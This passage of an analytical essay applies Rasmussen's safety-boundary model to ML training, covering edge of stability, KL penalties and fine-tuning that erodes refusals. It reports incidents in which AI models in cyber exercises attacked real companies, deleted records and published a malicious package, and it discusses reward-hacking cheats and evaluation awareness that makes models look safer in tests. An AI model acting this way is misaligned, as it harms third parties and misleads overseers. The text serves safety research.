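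Another unrewarded trait did grow in the same family of models. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Such remarks can make a model look safer in tests than it is. They were rare in pretraining, at about 1 per cent, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning and collapsed when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They rose again with RLVR, and about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled them. Presumably nobody rewarded these remarks. If so, the Price equation implies that they covaried positively with whatever supervised fine-tuning and RLVR reinforced and negatively with whatever the preference training reinforced, so whether an unrewarded trait grows depends on what else is being reinforced.

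Roe and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own outputs and found that this mostly amplified nothing. The Price equation gives the same expectation if nobody filters the outputs, because training then repeats a random sample of answers, and the covariance between being repeated and having any given trait is zero on average. Chance still slightly changes how common a trait is. If 10 per cent of answers have the trait and each round uses 1,000 answers, the share typically rises or falls by about one percentage point per round. A filter can change this expectation even if it isn't designed to select for the trait. If it keeps only correct answers, and correct answers flatter the user more often than wrong ones, each round trains on a sample with more flattery than the model's unfiltered outputs.

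## Does training have a safety boundary, and what pushes a learner back from it?

A model that becomes more flattering has changed its behaviour, but this corresponds to an accident only if there is a limit for it to cross. Learners have at least three kinds of limit. Training becomes unstable beyond the numerical limit, no policy can achieve results beyond the performance limit, and behaviour is unsafe beyond the safety limit. Only the safety limit corresponds to Rasmussen's safety boundary, although the best evidence that learners move to a limit concerns numerical stability.

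### The edge of stability

Suppose the loss is ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. If η is 0.01 and the curvature is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x lands on the other side of the minimum, half as far away. At a curvature of 200 the multiplier is −1, and x jumps back and forth forever. At 210 it is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than a hundred times as far away as at the start. The limit on curvature is therefore 2/η, or 200 here.

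A network has a different curvature in each direction, and the direction with the highest curvature reaches the limit first. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when every step used all the data, the highest curvature usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters began to oscillate along the direction of highest curvature once that curvature passed 200, and the loss jumped about 215 steps later. Training did not break down, and the loss began to fall again, unevenly, while the curvature hovered near the limit. In another run, cutting the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.0067 raised the limit to 300, and the curvature immediately started to climb toward it.

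Training literally migrates to a boundary here, though nobody designed it to. Training is also faster there. In one comparison, it took 3,700 steps with a learning rate small enough to avoid the boundary and 1,000 with a larger one. Rasmussen similarly wrote that commercial success in a competitive environment means exploiting the benefits of working at the fringes of accepted practice.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain that the learner's own oscillation pushes it back. An oscillation of size x adds ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the curvature, so each extra unit of curvature adds ½x². Suppose that each extra unit also comes with a fall of 0.5 in the loss, because the parameters that fit the data better lie in a steeper region. As long as x is below 1, the fall is larger than the addition, and the curvature rises.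 When x exceeds 1, the addition is larger, and gradient descent moves toward lower curvature. The oscillation then shrinks and the curvature can rise again. On average, training follows only the part of the downhill direction that does not raise the curvature further. The team derived an equation for this average path by informal reasoning, but it accurately predicted the long-run path of several kinds of network. It does not explain why the curvature rises to begin with.

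Crossing this limit therefore produces its own counter gradient, whereas a lapse behind several layers of defence at work may produce none.

The evidence is less clear-cut for ordinary training with random batches. For plain SGD, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) describes a different measure, based on the curvature of each batch's loss, that settles at 2/η. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found that language models with up to 787 million parameters spent much of their training at the edge, except when the learning rate or the batch was small enough. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports the edge in models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the curvature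 rises only if it starts below the level where it would settle and the effective learning rate allows it to increase.

None of this concerns safe behaviour. Curvature describes how the loss changes around the current parameters, whatever the loss measures, so a network that learns to detect tumours and one that learns to write fraudulent emails can both reach the edge. An engineer can double the limit on curvature by halving the learning rate, but that alone does not make any of the network's answers safer. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues did not know whether solutions with high curvature differed in any important way from others.

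### What policies can achieve

The delivery robot earns 1.0 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one, so no policy can average more than 1.0 per trip. A robot that reaches this limit has done what its developers wanted. It cannot go past the limit, whereas people can cross all three limits in Rasmussen's diagram.

When a robot is trained for both reward and safety, its limit is a frontier, the set of trade-offs where it can't improve one without reducing the other. Suppose the short route is safe on 90 per cent of trips and the long one is always safe. A robot that divides its trips equally earns 0.8 and is safe 95 per cent of the time. Other mixes of the two routes fall on the same straight line, along which more reward means less safety. If there is also a bridge that earns 0.95 and is always safe, that line is not the frontier, but a robot that has not tried the bridge will stay on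 the line.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found something similar in language models that use simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to work out that it should not delete important files. A second model grades each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. Plaut trained four models for safety, helpfulness, one after the other, or both together. Across all versions, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Training for both aims only moved a model to another point on the line.

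Yet the training data included agents that scored highly on both, for example by using tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options. The line therefore shows the result of this training rather than the limit of what policies can achieve. At that limit, reducing effort must also reduce safety, as in Rasmussen's layout. Short of it, a better method could improve both, but Plaut's models did not learn one from the examples in the data.

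### When crossing costs the learner something

The limit of safe behaviour affects training only if it is built into the reward or the environment. Suppose the robot's short route again crosses a frozen lake, and on each crossing the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of falling through the ice and earning nothing for that trip. If the simulator then puts it back on the road for the next trip, the short route earns an average of 0.99 per trip and the long one 0.6, so the robot learns to cross the ice.

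Now suppose a fall ends the episode, so the robot also loses the reward for all its remaining trips.

| Trips in an episode | Always the short route | Always the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.8 | 60 |
| 200 | 85.7 | 120 |

The ice is equally dangerous in both rows, but the robot loses enough by falling to make the long route better only in the longer episode. If the robot can also count its trips, the best policy is to take the long route until 50 trips remain and the short one from then on, because a fall near the end loses it less. A developer who tested only the first 150 trips of a long episode would see the robot take the safer route every time.

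The developers could instead let the episode continue and subtract points for each fall. Any penalty above 39 points makes the long route better on every trip.

### Crossing and coming back

In Rasmussen's account, crossing the safety boundary may lead to an accident if it can't be reversed. A simulated robot that falls through ice starts the next episode back on land, so it can learn from thousands of falls. Developers can also restore an earlier copy of its parameters if training goes wrong. These resets make crossing the boundary much less serious for a learner than for a ferry crew, as long as the learner's actions affect only the simulation.

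In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents that occurred during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to obtain a secret from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

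Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Ending the exercises could not undo any of this. Both incidents were containment failures during evaluation, not examples of a policy changing through training.

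Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the internet was real, but it continued in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

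Anthropic's investigation found no single root cause for the models' biased reading of the evidence, and the bias did not increase during the reinforcement-learning runs it examined. Training in which every episode resets could be a cause, since a learner that has never faced a lasting consequence has had little reason to check for one, but the investigation does not establish this. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced the bias on a separate test.

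Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the four incidents. Isolation works whatever the model is inclined to do, but it isn't available when the task requires a connection, and safety then depends on what the model has learned to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

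### A penalty that acts like a spring

The nearest counterpart in training to Rasmussen's safety campaigns is a penalty applied at every update. Like the campaigns, it works only while it is kept up.

In the crew example, the shortcut earns 0.2 more than the careful method. If the developers subtract 0.3 each time the learner uses the shortcut, its advantage becomes −0.1 and its use declines. But if a monitor catches only 60 per cent of uses, the average penalty is 0.18, so the shortcut keeps an advantage of 0.02 and still spreads, but more slowly than it would with no penalty.

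A KL penalty needs no monitor, because it measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. For a choice between two actions, the penalty is

β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Here p is the current probability of the shortcut, p₀ is its probability in the reference policy, and β is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the average push on the shortcut's logit θ was 0.2 × p(1 − p). With it, the push becomes

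p(1 − p) × [0.2 − β(θ − θ₀)]

where θ₀ is the reference policy's logit. The term β(θ − θ₀) acts like a spring, pulling back harder the further the learner moves. The two pushes balance when θ has risen by 0.2/β, which multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^(0.2/β).

If the reference policy uses the shortcut 5 per cent of the time, the odds of using it are 1 to 19. A penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, and use of the shortcut settles at 28 per cent. A weight of 0.02 multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and use settles above 99 per cent. The table also includes a reference policy that uses the shortcut on 1 occasion in 1,000.

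| Penalty weight | Final use, from 5 per cent | Final use, from 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| 0.2 | 12.5 per cent | 0.27 per cent |
| 0.1 | 28.0 per cent | 0.73 per cent |
| 0.05 | 74.2 per cent | 5.2 per cent |
| 0.02 | 99.9 per cent | 95.7 per cent |
| None | approaches 100 per cent | approaches 100 per cent |

Safety training before reinforcement learning corresponds to moving from the middle column to the right-hand one. Without a penalty, it only delays the shortcut, as in the earlier example of the loading crew. The safer starting point has a lasting effect if a KL penalty pulls the learner back toward it, but a penalty weight of 0.02 is too small to keep the learner there.

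The general formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics. β corresponds to temperature. The formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, but a real training run may not reach it.

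### What the spring does not hold

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, whether dangerous or not. If the reference policy used the shortcut 95 per cent of the time, the penalty would discourage a switch to the careful method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a penalty for raising the probability of answers to which the reference policy gave low probability. That helps against strange answers that exploit errors in the reward, but not against cheating that is already common under the reference policy.

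The penalty also does not help choose between answers with the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the ratio of two such answers' probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. Training can still make cheating more common overall. Suppose a model passes an easy problem half the time, and 10 per cent of those passes are cheats. It passes a hard problem 1 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of those passes are cheats. With equal numbers of attempts at each, cheats make up 11 per cent of all passes. If training raises both pass rates to nearly 100 per cent, the ratio of cheats to honest passes on each problem stays the same, but cheats now make up 45 per cent of all passes. The increase comes entirely from hard problems the model rarely passed before.

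Developers sometimes replace the reference policy with the current one during training, so the penalty then pulls the learner toward its new position. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this lead to the same best policy as a single round with the penalty weight divided by k. With a weight of 0.1, use of the shortcut rises from 5 per cent to 28, 74, 95.5, 99.4 and finally 99.9 per cent over five rounds. Each round looks like a limited departure from the previous policy, but the five together have the same effect as one round with a weight of 0.02. A company that judges each year's practice against the previous year's has the same problem, which resembles the moving limit in Morrison and Wears's simulation. In experiments, however, replacing the reference policy led to better results on the developers'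 true goal than using a lower weight from the start, so the calculation doesn't capture everything.

### Harmless training after safety training

A learner is safer than a workplace in one respect. If developers remove a penalty and stop training, the parameters no longer change, so the policy cannot move back. In a workplace, the cost and effort gradients continue after a safety campaign ends. The comparable case for a model is further training without the penalty, which customers often do when they adapt a model to their own tasks.

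In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples, then trained all the copies on ordinary, harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common training method that restricts how the parameters can change.

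| Model | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, original | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

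The full-parameter runs with 100 examples made only about 25 updates. The models' general knowledge declined much less than their refusals. On a broad test of knowledge, the original Llama model's score fell from 69 to 55 per cent and the original Qwen model's from 74 to 70.

Guo and colleagues also trained models on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. More than half of the Llama models' answers to harmful requests were still unsafe, so training data can weaken refusal without pushing directly against it. This may be because the harmless examples contain no refusals, so training on them makes compliance more probable in general, and answers to harmful requests depend on many of the same parameters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises other researchers' proposals that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, or that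 models tend to return to behaviour learned in their much larger pretraining.

The loss was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after the 100 harmless ones, and 50 were enough after 5,000. When the researchers copied the internal activity of a safe model's final layer into a damaged one, they recovered 96.9 per cent of its preference for refusing. A model that stops refusing therefore seems to keep most of what it needs to refuse. A short safety campaign after each round of fine-tuning may be worthwhile for this reason, though it does not protect anyone who uses the model before then. The tests covered only mid-sized models, and none whose safety training used reinforcement learning from human feedback.

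### Safety training that lasted

Plaut expected a similar collapse in tool-using agents but did not find one. Plaut first trained the models for safety, because the original models tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut then trained the safer models to be more helpful, and they kept 84 per cent of their safety gain, measured against a model trained only for helpfulness. For example, if the model trained only for helpfulness scored 1.0 for safety, one trained only for safety scored 2.5, and one trained for safety and then helpfulness scored 2.26, the last model would keep 1.26 points of the 1.5-point gain, or 84 per cent.

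This does not contradict Guo and colleagues, because Plaut's second stage penalised departures from the safety-trained model throughout. Plaut also used LoRA, which protected refusals fairly well in the other study when there were few examples. The tasks differed too, since an agent can be both careful and helpful, but a model cannot both refuse a request and answer it. Repeating Plaut's experiment and removing only the penalty would show how much of the 84 per cent depends on it.

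In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether beneficial traits persist through deliberately harmful training. They replaced 5 per cent of the standard data in a reinforcement-learning run with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This counter gradient was present throughout the run. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model given the same amount of standard training.

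The team then trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 drop for a comparison model. But on a general test of misaligned behaviour, where higher scores are better, its score fell by only 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. The training in beneficial traits did little to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour, but the damage spread much less to other behaviour.

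In the drift-diffusion equation, a reflecting wall limits how far a campaign can push the operating point from the boundary, which leaves little room for lasting protection. A logit has no such wall, so longer safety training can add protection that a test does not detect. For example, a learner that takes the shortcut once in 1,000 occasions and one that takes it once in 100,000 will both probably score zero on a test of 100 answers, but the second needs about 100 times as many loadings before the shortcut becomes common. Figures from Guo and colleagues weakly support this idea. Copies trained on 256 and 10,000 safety examples both scored zero at first, but those with more safety training lost less of that protection after training on 100 harmless examples with all parameters free to change.

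Jagadeesh and colleagues cannot yet attribute the persistence to the beneficial traits. The comparison model in the fine-tuning experiment had not gone through reinforcement learning, and a long run of any kind of reinforcement learning might have made the other model's behaviour harder to change. A second experiment used harmful prompts instead of fine-tuning, and its comparison model had received the same amount of standard reinforcement learning. Across five health evaluations, a prompt asking for bad medical advice lowered that model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and lowered the score of the model trained on beneficial traits from 0.455 to 0.336. The traits therefore seem to help against harmful instructions, but it will remain unclear whether they also help against harmful training until somebody repeats the fine-tuning experiment with the second comparison model.
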